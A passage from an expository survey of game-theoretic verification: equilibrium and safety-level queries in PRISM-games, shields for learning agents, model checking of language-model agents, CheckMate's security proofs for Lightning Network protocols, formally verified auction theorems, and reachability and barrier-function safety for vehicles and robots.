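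A second kind of query concerns equilibrium. If "speed2" lists the other agent's payoffs, the query is

```
<<agent:other>>max=? (R{"speed1"}[C<=1] + R{"speed2"}[C<=1])
```

PRISM-games looks for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the provider game, two equilibria tie at a total of 10, and the tool breaks ties in favour of the player listed first. It would report 6 for the agent and 4 for its neighbour if the user listed the agent first, and the reverse if the user listed the neighbour first. In either case, the agent's reported payoff is an optimistic benchmark for its safety level.

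### Two robots that could cooperate

In the paper's main case study, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid, and each tries to reach the other's corner. They move simultaneously, and a quarter of the time a robot moves in a direction adjacent to the one it chose. The table gives the probability that robot 1, with no time limit, reaches its goal without a crash.

| Grid | What robot 1 can enforce | In the best equilibrium |
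|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

A designer who requires a 95% chance of safe arrival would reject the 5 × 5 grid based on the first figure but accept it based on the second. The robots have no reason to crash into each other, and with unlimited time they can arrange their routes to avoid it. The first figure is appropriate if the other robot might be faulty or hostile.

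Even that figure doesn't cover everything a faulty robot might do, because robots in the model always move towards their goals until they reach them. The hostile robot can choose its route to cause a crash, but it can't stop in a narrow place or turn round and chase another robot.

On a 24 × 24 grid, the model has 330,626 states and about 23 million transitions. With a limit of 24 steps, PRISM-games took about four minutes to compute what robot 1 could enforce and 29 minutes to compute the equilibrium.

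### What holds in equilibrium

The equilibrium query in PRISM-games concerns one equilibrium, although a system may have many. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies the more general problem of checking what happens when all agents choose strategies that form an equilibrium. A designer may want to know whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents EVE, a tool that takes a model of the system, a goal for each agent and a claim about equilibrium behaviour.

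Suppose the car has left the level crossing, and the train and the controller both want the train to cross. Neither can enforce this alone. In one equilibrium, the train asks to cross and the controller lets it. In another, the controller would refuse any request and the train never makes one. Neither can get the train across by changing only its own strategy, so "the train crosses" holds in some Nash equilibria but not all.

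The second equilibrium depends on the controller being ready to refuse a request that it would be better off granting. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even points those strategies never lead to. The train crosses in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. It would enter if cleared, so the controller would grant its request, and the train would therefore ask. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies verification under both kinds of equilibrium.

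What an agent can enforce corresponds to its safety level, and rational verification corresponds to equilibrium analysis. Just as no equilibrium gives an agent less than its safety level, an agent that can enforce its goal achieves it in every Nash equilibrium. This holds only for the agent's own goal. The controller can also enforce that the train never crosses, but the train still crosses in the first equilibrium because crossing serves the controller's goal.

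*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* argues for rational verification with the example of a self-driving car whose first priority is its passenger's safety. If every other driver might be part of a plot to kill the passenger, the car should stay in the garage. This is a fair criticism of treating all other drivers as one enemy. But a result about equilibria doesn't cover the much more likely case of a driver who falls asleep.

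### What the answers cost

Alur and colleagues showed that a program can check an ATL formula in time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the formula's length. Other questions about the same model can be much harder to answer.

| Question | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Can a group enforce a simple condition (ATL)? | Proportional to transitions × formula length |
| Can a group enforce a complex pattern over time (ATL*)? | Doubly exponential |
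| Does a pattern hold in some or all equilibria? | Doubly exponential |
| Can one agent with partial information enforce a simple condition? | Exponential |
| Can a team with partial information and perfect memory do so? | No algorithm can always answer |

An example of a complex pattern is "either the train eventually stops asking, or the controller clears it again and again forever". Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. For ATL*, n depends on the length of the formula, which is usually short. If that length is fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Gutierrez and colleagues also found that restricting goals to the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening" greatly reduces the computation needed for rational verification, in several settings to polynomial time.

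*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) extends ATL* to check whether a group has a single strategy that both enforces a pattern and guarantees a given long-run average payoff. Suppose a machine earns 1 in each step that it works and nothing in a step spent on maintenance, and it must keep returning for maintenance forever. It can average 0.99 by working 99 steps between maintenance steps, but it needs enough memory to count them. The required memory can grow in proportion to the denominator of the target, which is 100 here. For a guarantee on a single average payoff, model checking still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as in ATL* without payoffs.

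In practice, the number of states is often the main obstacle. A system with 30 on/off variables can have more than a billion states. In the robot model, doubling the side of the grid multiplies the number of states by about 16, and adding a third robot to the 24 × 24 grid would raise the number to roughly 190 million. The largest models that Kwiatkowska and colleagues analysed had just over three million states. Where agents had real choices in almost every state, a two-hour run could handle hundreds of thousands of states when computing what an agent can enforce, and tens of thousands when computing equilibria.

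Partial information is a more fundamental problem. A single agent that can't see the whole state can track the set of states it might be in. With 20 states there are up to about a million such sets, so the check takes exponential time but always finishes. Members of a team may each see something different, and each must choose actions that fit what its partners will do based on what they have seen.

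If team members also remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the team can enforce its goal. Alur and colleagues based this result on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) later gave a formal proof by showing that such a team can simulate any computer program. An algorithm that could decide every case could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

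The problem can still be solved for some kinds of systems. A poker hand ends after a limited number of moves, so a program can in principle examine every way it could play out. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem is also solvable for some games without such a limit. These include games with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next.

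### Shields for learned agents

Neural networks are usually too complicated to check directly, so a shield checks the agent's surroundings instead. Before the agent acts, the shield removes any action that could take the agent out of the region where it can still enforce safety. With the broken-down car on the crossing, that region was Away and Waiting, so a shield would stop a learned controller from clearing the train. The controller could still learn whether to refuse a request or leave it pending.

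*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal while an adversary tries to catch it. For each possible action, a model checker computes the lowest probability of capture that the agent can still ensure afterwards against a worst-case adversary. The shield then blocks every action for which this probability is above zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary, without needing to learn evasion by getting caught.

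In a second test, the agent could slip into lava, and the shields allowed each action a risk of 1% or 0.1%. The total risk can be much higher, because an agent that took 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of an accident, would have a 63% chance of at least one accident. Both tests took place in simulated worlds that the model described correctly. A shield for a physical robot could let through an unsafe action if the floor were more slippery than in its model.

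When several agents have shields, each shield must restrict its agent without information about what the others are about to do. Suppose two robots can each enter a doorway or wait, and they crash only if both enter. If each robot's shield allowed both actions, they could still crash, so one robot's shield must forbid entering. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies how to make such choices automatically. In its own tests, one shield prevented all collisions while the agents still reached their goals at a high rate. Large problems remain difficult. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) speeds up the computation by dividing a problem into connected parts and computing their shields in parallel.

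### Checking language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply model checking to language models that choose actions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that describes a state to the language model in words, turns the reply into an action, and repeats this for every state that the action can lead to. The probabilistic model checker Storm then calculates whether the resulting behaviour meets a safety requirement. The tool builds only the states that the language model's choices can reach, which can save a great deal of computation.

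The result applies only if the agent's choice depends only on the current state. Most deployed agents also respond to earlier messages, so an agent that passed the check could act differently in the same state after a different conversation. Adding the history to the state soon makes the model too large to check. With 100 possible situations per step, a record of the last five steps has ten billion possible values.

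*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks the text itself. It treats text generation as a Markov chain, a system in which the current state fixes the probability of each next state, and calculates how likely the output is to have a given property. The number of possible texts grows quickly here too. With five candidates for each word, there are nearly ten million possible ten-word texts.

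A Markov chain also has no opponent. The calculated probability holds only for the inputs and environment in the model, so it doesn't limit what a user could achieve by choosing messages to mislead the agent. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) includes several trained agents but checks them with their learned behaviour fixed, so the result may no longer apply if one is trained further.

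*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found only one study in its survey that used probabilistic checks on language-model agents. That study's system, ProbGuard, uses a Markov chain. None of the surveyed studies used PRISM-style model checking on an agent's plans. The paper recommends learning a Markov chain from records of an agent's behaviour and checking requirements such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01". This would help find faults in ordinary use, but an attacker would look for situations that rarely or never occur in those records, and the learned chain would have little or no information about them.

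## Automated proofs that honest participants in a protocol cannot lose

Model checkers such as PRISM-games work with numerical payoffs. A payment protocol has to work for any sum of money, so checking it with one set of balances and fees would cover very few of the cases it has to handle. CheckMate, a tool developed mainly at TU Wien, accepts symbols in place of numbers. It can prove that honest participants never lose money, whatever the others do, for all balances and fees that satisfy stated conditions.

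### Why cryptographic proofs are not enough

CheckMate's main test case is the Lightning Network, which lets people exchange bitcoins without recording every payment on the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger. Two people open a channel by depositing money together. They pay each other by signing new statements of how the deposit is divided. To close the channel, they can sign a final division together, or either can post the latest statement on the blockchain.

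A cheat can post an old statement from a time when his balance was higher. Cryptography can't prevent this, because both people signed the statement. So the protocol makes anyone who closes a channel alone wait for the money. During the wait, the other person can take the whole deposit by proving that the statement is out of date, but has to pay a transaction fee to do so.

The protocol therefore relies on the victim finding it worthwhile to punish the cheat. Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols*, point out that cryptographic proofs don't cover such questions, which are argued informally instead. These proofs compare a protocol with an ideal version that must allow everything participants can do, rational or not, so they can miss an attack that uses only permitted moves.

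The table follows an example from their paper. A and B each deposited 5, and the fee is 2. Gains and losses are relative to the current balances.

| Current balances (A, B) | Old balances A posts | B's result if it punishes A | B's result if it ignores A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 5, 5 | +1 | −2 |
| 1.8, 8.2 | 3, 7 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 1, 9 | 1.8, 8.2 | −1 | −0.8 |

When A has 3 left, B profits from punishing A for cheating. When A has 1.8 left, B loses at least 0.2, but A loses its entire 1.8, so only a malicious A would cheat. When A has 1 left, B loses less by not punishing A, and A gains 0.8 from cheating. Rain and colleagues conclude that neither party should let the other's balance fall below the fee.

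### What CheckMate proves

The user describes a protocol as a game tree in which participants take turns and see all earlier moves, and marks one path through the tree as honest. A payoff is what a participant receives minus what it is owed. CheckMate then checks three properties:

- Weak immunity: each participant can follow the honest path and never end with a negative payoff, whatever all the others do.
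- Collusion resilience: the participants have strategies that follow the honest path and leave no group, short of all of them together, able to raise its total payoff by deviating.
- Practicality: the honest path is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so selfish participants have reason to follow it.

Weak immunity requires a participant's safety level to be at least zero. The participant must follow the honest path as long as the others do, so it can't protect itself by refusing to take part. Randomising wouldn't raise the guarantee, because everyone sees all earlier moves. Weak immunity is less strict than the t-immunity of Abraham and colleagues, since it lets others reduce a participant's gain as long as they don't cause a loss.

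*CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these properties with a simplified model of closing a channel. A has a balance of a, B has b, the fee is f, and A can gain d by posting an old statement. Getting money out of the channel has a small benefit α, and waiting for it has a small cost ε. Both are infinitesimals, meaning they are positive but smaller than any amount of money.

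| A's action | B's reply | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes alone, honestly | None | α − ε | α |
| Proposes a fair joint closing | Signs | α | α |
| Proposes a fair joint closing | Ignores it | −a | −b |
| Posts an old statement | Punishes A | −a | a − f + α |
| Posts an old statement | Ignores it | d + α − ε | −d + α |

Suppose the honest path is for A to close alone. A then gets α − ε, which is non-negative if α ≥ ε. B must be safe after each of A's three actions. If A closes honestly, B gets α. If A proposes a joint closing, B can get α by signing. If A posts an old statement, B loses by ignoring it, because α is smaller than any d, so B has to punish A, which is safe only if a ≥ f. Weak immunity therefore holds exactly when α ≥ ε and a ≥ f.

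Practicality fails because B would sign a joint closing, so a selfish A would propose one and earn α instead of α − ε. Collusion resilience holds because B can deter A from proposing a joint closing by planning to ignore the proposal, even though ignoring it would cost B its whole balance. To protect itself, B should sign. Brugger and colleagues let participants use a different strategy for each property, because the right defence may depend on the attack. But B can't both sign and ignore the same proposal, so collusion resilience means little here without practicality.

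If joint closing is the honest path instead, weak immunity fails in this small tree, because B can ignore the proposal and leave A's money locked up. The small tree leaves out A's option to respond by closing alone. The full model includes it, and weak immunity then holds as long as both balances are at least f.

The full closing model has only 221 nodes but about 16 trillion combinations of strategies. CheckMate translates the tree into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that decides whether such formulas can be true. In the small tree, a and f are both positive but either could be larger, so CheckMate considers a ≥ f and a < f separately. It finds a safe strategy for B in the first case and an attack by A in the second. It can also compute the weakest extra condition that makes the property hold, which here includes a ≥ f. Brugger and colleagues prove that the method neither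 misses an attack in the model nor reports a false one.

### The attack on Lightning's routing

People without a shared channel can pay each other through intermediaries. Suppose A wants to send B 100 through three intermediaries who charge 1 each. B chooses a secret and gives A its hash, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal it. A then promises the first intermediary 103 in exchange for the secret. The first promises the second 102, the second promises the third 101, and the third promises B 100. B reveals the secret to collect its 100, and each intermediary in turn uses the secret to collect from the person before them.

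In the Wormhole attack, the third intermediary sends the secret directly to the first. The first collects 103 from A and pays the second nothing, while the third has paid B 100. The first and third together earn 3 instead of 2, so collusion resilience fails. The second intermediary gets no fee, although its money stays locked until the promises expire.

CheckMate finds this attack automatically, though cryptographers had already described it in 2019. The tool also shows that no restriction on the amounts would prevent the attack, so the protocol itself has to change. Fulgor, a variant that Rain and colleagues also modelled, gives each intermediary a different secret, which makes the shortcut useless.

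Routing also fails weak immunity, because any participant can stop responding and leave other people's money locked for a while. Fulgor doesn't prevent this attack, known as griefing. Brugger and colleagues therefore introduced weaker immunity, which ignores infinitesimal losses, and Lightning's routing satisfies it. Treating a delay as an infinitesimal loss is reasonable if delays are occasional. But infinitesimal losses never add up to real money, so in the model a million blocked payments still cost less than a cent, while an intermediary whose funds are locked most of the time would consider the loss significant.

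Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, rewrote the program and cut the running time for their largest routing model from 479 seconds to 11. The table combines their running times with results from the next version. The 0.3-second time covers both honest ways of closing a channel.

| Model | Nodes | Weak immunity | Weaker immunity | Collusion resilience | Practicality | Time in 2024 |
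|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint closing | 221 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.3 s |
| Routing, 3 participants | 21,688 | No | Yes | No | No | 7 s |
| Unlocking phase of routing, 5 participants | 36,113 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 11 s |
| Routing, 4 participants | 144,342,306 | No | Yes | No | No | Not attempted |

*Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) analysed the four-participant model by splitting the tree into parts. A yes or no for each part isn't enough. In the small closing tree, for example, the part after a joint proposal is unsafe for A, but this doesn't matter if the honest A never makes the proposal. The new version therefore records which participants are safe in each part, which groups can't profit there, and which payoffs selfish play could produce.

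The complete tree for the four-participant routing model would not fit in the 200 gigabytes of disk space available. The program generated 1,440 parts of it one at a time, analysed each, and kept only the results, which left a tree of 1,836 nodes. Splitting can slow the analysis, and checking practicality for joint closing took 2.1 seconds instead of 0.3. But a deliberately bloated model of tic-tac-toe took 37 seconds with splitting, while the older version had not finished after eight hours. Going from three participants to four made the routing model more than 6,000 times as large, so long payment routes will remain too large to analyse unless someone finds a way to reason about all lengths at once.

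### Auction theorems that a computer has checked

CheckMate handles one finite tree at a time, but a theorem about auctions should hold for any number of bidders and any bids. To check such a theorem, researchers use a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

Lange, Caminati and colleagues (2013), in *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers*, tested four systems on Vickrey's 1961 theorem about second-price auctions. The theorem states that bidding one's true valuation is never worse than any other bid, and that the item then goes to the bidder who values it most. The first part has a short proof. If the highest rival bid is r, a bidder with valuation v either wins and pays r or loses the auction, so it can earn at most the larger of v − r and 0. A truthful bid earns exactly that. A truthful bidder therefore never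 ends with a loss, so truthful bidding also meets the condition of weak immunity.

*An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) proves the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle. The main file has 185 lines, and the whole project has 404. Testing could not establish the same result, because ten bidders with 100 possible bids each produce 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3,000 years to test at a billion per second, and the theorem is not limited to ten bidders. Proof assistants also catch errors that human readers miss, such as the wrong exponent in Tennenholtz's auction result.

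*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) uses Isabelle to prove the required properties of auctions in which people bid on combinations of goods, and to generate the program that runs the auction. No programmer has to translate the rules by hand, which could introduce bugs that the proof doesn't cover. *Budget Imbalance Criteria for Auctions* (2014) proves that in Vickrey's auction and a wide class of others, the participants' payments can't add up to zero for every set of bids.

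Vickrey's theorem doesn't rule out collusion against the seller. If two bidders value an item at 10 and 8 and both bid truthfully, the first gets it for 8. If the second agrees to bid 0, the first pays nothing, and they can share the savings. In a small auction model with four participants, CheckMate also found that the auctioneer and one bidder could collude to get that bidder the item.

Recent projects use a proof assistant called Lean. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) proves in 4,768 lines that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers games between programs that can read each other's code. Proofs about such programs are long and easy to get wrong by hand, and the project aims partly to help language models search for new ones. Lean checks a proof the same way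 whether a person or an AI system wrote it. People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, because Lean can't check whether they describe the intended game.

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) applies a similar division of labour to a trading card game. A Python program, which nobody needs to trust, proposes an equilibrium, and Lean verifies it with exact fractions. The paper presents this as protection against mistyped win rates, but Lean rejects a wrong win rate only if it makes the claim false.

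### Where the model and the real protocol differ

A proof about a protocol can be correct and still miss an attack because its model leaves out an action or a payment. *Model Checking the Security of the Lightning Network* (2025) proves that Lightning is secure, while CheckMate finds that its routing is not. Both results are correct, because the 2025 model leaves out fees and the Wormhole attack steals only fees. A game model that Paolo Zappalà and colleagues published in 2020 also left out fees, and it didn't allow anyone to post an old statement.

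CheckMate's closing model assumes that B always notices when A cheats and that B's punishment always reaches the blockchain. In practice, B may be offline, or the network may be too congested to process B's transaction in time. A could also bribe the miners, who decide which transactions to record. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) criticises CheckMate for analysing protocols in isolation, even though incentives in one protocol can affect behaviour in another. Bocevska and colleagues leave outside events such as price changes to future work.

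The software may also depart from the protocol, for example by skipping a required check. Isabelle can generate an auction program from verified definitions, but CheckMate's users have to build a game tree from a protocol's description. *Game Modeling of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) offers principles for building the tree faithfully. Bocevska and colleagues hope to generate the trees from source code, which would remove one source of error.

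Participants may also have interests that the payoffs don't include. Suppose A works for a rival payment company that would earn 1,000 if customers lost confidence in Lightning. A would give up 1.8 to make B lose 0.2. Practicality and collusion resilience would no longer be reasons to expect honest behaviour, because they assume that A's payoffs are correct. Weak immunity doesn't depend on A's motives, so B would still be safe if A's balance were at least as large as the fee.

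## Reachability analysis for vehicles and robots

A vehicle's safety guarantee, like weak immunity in a payment protocol, need not depend on what others want. The designers of a self-driving car can't know whether the driver ahead will be drunk or malicious, but they know roughly how hard a car can brake. Reachability analysis uses such limits to find the states from which another vehicle could force a collision, however well the self-driving car responds. Model checkers do the same for systems with finitely many states, but positions and speeds vary continuously, so engineers need different mathematics.

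### A leader that may brake at any moment

Suppose one car follows another on a single-lane road, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower can brake at up to 6 m/s² and the leader at up to 8 m/s². The worst case for the follower is that the leader brakes as hard as it can until it stops, and the follower's best response is to brake fully too. A car that brakes at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, which is 56.25 m for the leader and 75 m for the follower. If the follower reacts instantly, it needs a gap of at least 18.75 m to be sure of avoiding a collision.

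For a gap g, a follower's speed v and a leader's speed w, the smallest gap that the follower can guarantee is

V = the smaller of g and g + w²/16 − v²/12.

| Gap | Follower's speed | Leader's speed | V | Can the leader force a collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 11.25 m | No |
| 15 m | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | −3.75 m | Yes |
| 30 m | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | −20 m | Yes |
| 30 m | 24 m/s | 20 m/s | 7 m | No |

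V is both a safety level in metres and the value of the zero-sum game in which the follower's payoff is the smallest gap.

Most vehicles move in ways too complicated for such a formula. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain how to compute the boundary between safe and unsafe states numerically. One of their examples is a pair of aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The designer supplies a function ℓ(x) that measures how far a state x is from failure, such as the distance between the aircraft minus five miles. A program then works backwards in small time steps. At each step, it sets V to the smaller of ℓ(x) and the best value that the vehicle can secure for the next moment against the opponent's worst reply. As the steps shrink, this rule becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation,

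min { ∂V/∂t + max over u of (min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)), ℓ(x) − V } = 0,

where u is the vehicle's action, d is the opponent's, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The vehicle can stay safe from any state where V is positive.

The opponent in this game can respond instantly to the vehicle's current action, but it can't foresee later ones. In the provider game without randomising, an agent that had to reveal its pick first got 3 instead of 4. The order of moves makes no difference in the car-following game, because full braking is the leader's most harmful action whatever the follower does.

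A safety filter can use V much as a shield uses its safe region. It lets the main controller act while V is well above zero and takes over when V gets close to zero.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a cheaper test that a vehicle can apply at every moment. It is a function h of the state that is negative in every forbidden state. The vehicle may take only actions that satisfy a condition such as

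dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. As *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains, a filter can choose the permitted action closest to the one the main controller wants. For many vehicles this is a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve within milliseconds.

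In the car-following example, h = g + w²/16 − v²/12 works. If the leader brakes fully and the follower's acceleration is a, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/6). With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ 6(h/v − 1). When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the follower may hold its speed at a gap of 48.75 m, must brake at 3.75 m/s² at 30 m, and must brake fully at 18.75 m. A larger γ would let it brake later and harder.

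The designer still has to find a suitable h, and the condition ensures safety only if its assumptions about others hold. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) makes different assumptions about people and robots. If a person might accelerate towards a robot at 0.5 m/s², a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can count on a relative deceleration of only 1.5 m/s². Two such robots can count on 4 m/s², but only if both run the filter and do their share of the braking.

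Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, tested a barrier against opponents trying to collide. Each aircraft estimates how soon another aircraft could hit it by pursuing it while it flew straight, and must keep this time above a threshold. In the simulation, eight aircraft flew back and forth across a crowded sphere while up to three pursuers chased them. Each run lasted 50,000 simulated seconds, and coming within 200 m counted as a collision. The table gives collisions per 100 seconds.

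| Pursuers | No filter | Barrier based on distance | Barrier based on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Three, 10% slower than the aircraft | 5.10 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| Three, 50% faster | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 |

The time-based filter also let the aircraft reach nearly twice as many waypoints as the distance-based one when there were pursuers. But when the aircraft flew in formation, the distance-based filter, unlike the time-based one, avoided the slower pursuers completely.

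Barthel Sorensen and colleagues prove that a filter of this kind can protect against every possible pursuer as long as it can find a permitted action. Two limitations could explain the 2.54 collisions per 100 seconds. First, an aircraft may be unable to turn or accelerate hard enough to take any permitted action. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when safety and physical limits conflict in this way. Second, the tested filter used a neural network to estimate the collision time for one particular style of pursuit. The network could overestimate that time, and a pursuer could fly differently.

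### When every pair is safe but the group is not

Calculating V exactly requires a grid that covers every combination of positions, headings and speeds. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) did this in less than an hour on a graphics card for two air taxis, described by five variables. A third air taxi would add four more variables. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid would be about six million times as large, and a calculation that took an hour would take around 700 years. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six variables.

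Neural networks can approximate V in larger problems. Teoh and colleagues train one to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation and improve it with simulated games in which one player tries many sequences of actions while the other follows the network's current estimate. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) applies a learned solution to a ten-variable game between two pursuers and an evader. But a network can label an unsafe state as safe. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) notes that the network's output is therefore not a certificate, and that the available corrections give only probabilistic bounds.

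The other common approach is to analyse each pair of vehicles separately and require a vehicle to satisfy all the pairwise conditions at once. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) does this for fleets of uncrewed boats, because a single barrier function for the whole fleet is hard to find.

Pairwise guarantees can fail with as few as three vehicles. Suppose three robots are in an aisle too narrow for them to pass each other. The middle one stands still while the others approach it from opposite sides at 2 m/s. Each can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and their centres must stay at least 1.5 m apart.

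| Pair | Distance now | Closest approach if both do their best |
|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | 3 m | 2 m |
| Middle and right | 3 m | 2 m |
| Left and right | 6 m | 2 m |

Any two of the robots can stay safe on their own, but all three together can't. The middle robot can back away from one neighbour only by moving towards the other. Even if the outer robots brake fully, they end up 2 m apart, but the middle robot needs 3 m between them.

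Wu and colleagues prove that such states also exist for three robots that can move freely in two dimensions. The designer can add a margin by basing each filter on only part of a robot's braking power, but no fixed margin works for every team size. If each filter is based on half the braking power, such states reappear with a line of four robots.

They also measured how often such conflicts matter in a simulated warehouse, where eight robots worked among four people who ignored them. The rules set minimum distances, such as 2 m between a person and a hazardous load. Without a filter, the robots broke a rule in every 40-second episode. With the filter, they broke one in 22% of episodes, and in 70% when the warehouse and the team were four times as large. In all 466 violations that Wu and colleagues traced, a robot had faced conflicting requirements within the previous second. Only 2–3% of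 all moments followed a conflict that closely, so the conflicts very probably caused the violations. Most violations were shallow, with a median deepest intrusion of 10–17% of the required distance. Training the policy with the filter running reduced the 22% to 12% and the 70% to 65%.

Choi and colleagues found the same problem with three air taxis, which can't stop in mid-air. Any two could have avoided each other, but the three came too close even though all were trying not to. They prove that an air taxi can avoid such conflicts if at most one other is near enough to force a loss of separation by flying as badly as possible. The first taxi can cooperate with that one, and the rest can keep their distance from the first whatever it does, though they may still get in each other's way.

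They therefore trained air taxis to avoid crowded encounters. When eight air taxis merged into one corridor towards San Francisco, the average trip took 451 seconds, compared with 676 for a policy trained without the safety filter. Near-collisions fell from 0.055% to 0.021% of recorded moments. When 16 air taxis used two crossing corridors, trips were again a third shorter, but near-collisions hardly changed.

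### Too cautious for traffic

Guarding against the worst case can leave a vehicle with no safe state. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed a self-driving car between two cars with human drivers. The self-driving car had safe states when only the driver in front was hostile, but none when the driver behind was hostile too, because the front car could brake while the rear one accelerated. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't guarantee that it will avoid a crash.

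Their alternative, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). A car must not cause an accident and must allow for reasonable mistakes by others, but it need not allow for everything that is physically possible. On a single-lane road, the follower assumes that the leader will brake at no more than a rate B. The follower may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and must then brake at a rate of at least b. The safe distance is

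vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. With the braking rates used earlier, a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of up to 2 m/s², two cars travelling at 30 m/s must keep 39 m apart. If the follower had to assume that the leader could stop instantly, the distance would be 95 m. For cars 5 m long, that would cut a lane's capacity from about 2,450 cars an hour to about 1,080.

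In exchange, RSS does not protect against a leader that brakes harder than B. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a follower at the RSS safe distance can hit it at about 42 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, since a car can't determine how well the one ahead brakes.

RSS also avoids the problem of the robot caught in the middle. Each nearby car places an upper limit on the follower's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at once. Because RSS has no such requirement, a car may follow every rule and still be hit from behind.

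*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rules for following another car prevent collisions, and carries the proof over to executable code. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that test driving can't replace such proofs. Engineers would have to drive a car for about 30 billion miles to show that it causes fewer than one fatal accident per billion hours, and start again after every change to its planning software. However, a proof about driving decisions doesn't prevent a collision if the cameras miss the car ahead.

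Another way to reduce caution is to learn the limits on other drivers' actions from how people drive. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with an estimated range of accelerations a nearby driver might use and widen it whenever the driver goes outside it. They report more efficient and comfortable driving in simulations and real-world experiments. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) also uses examples of driving to decide what a car should guard against.

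Learned limits can fail because a driver's first emergency stop may be unlike anything he has done before. If the leader in the motorway example has never braked harder than 3 m/s², a follower that takes this as the limit would calculate that it needs a gap of only 1.7 m. (The RSS formula would give zero, because it assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower.) Yang and colleagues' initial estimate can include the worst case, but the estimate only grows, so the car would then be as cautious as before.

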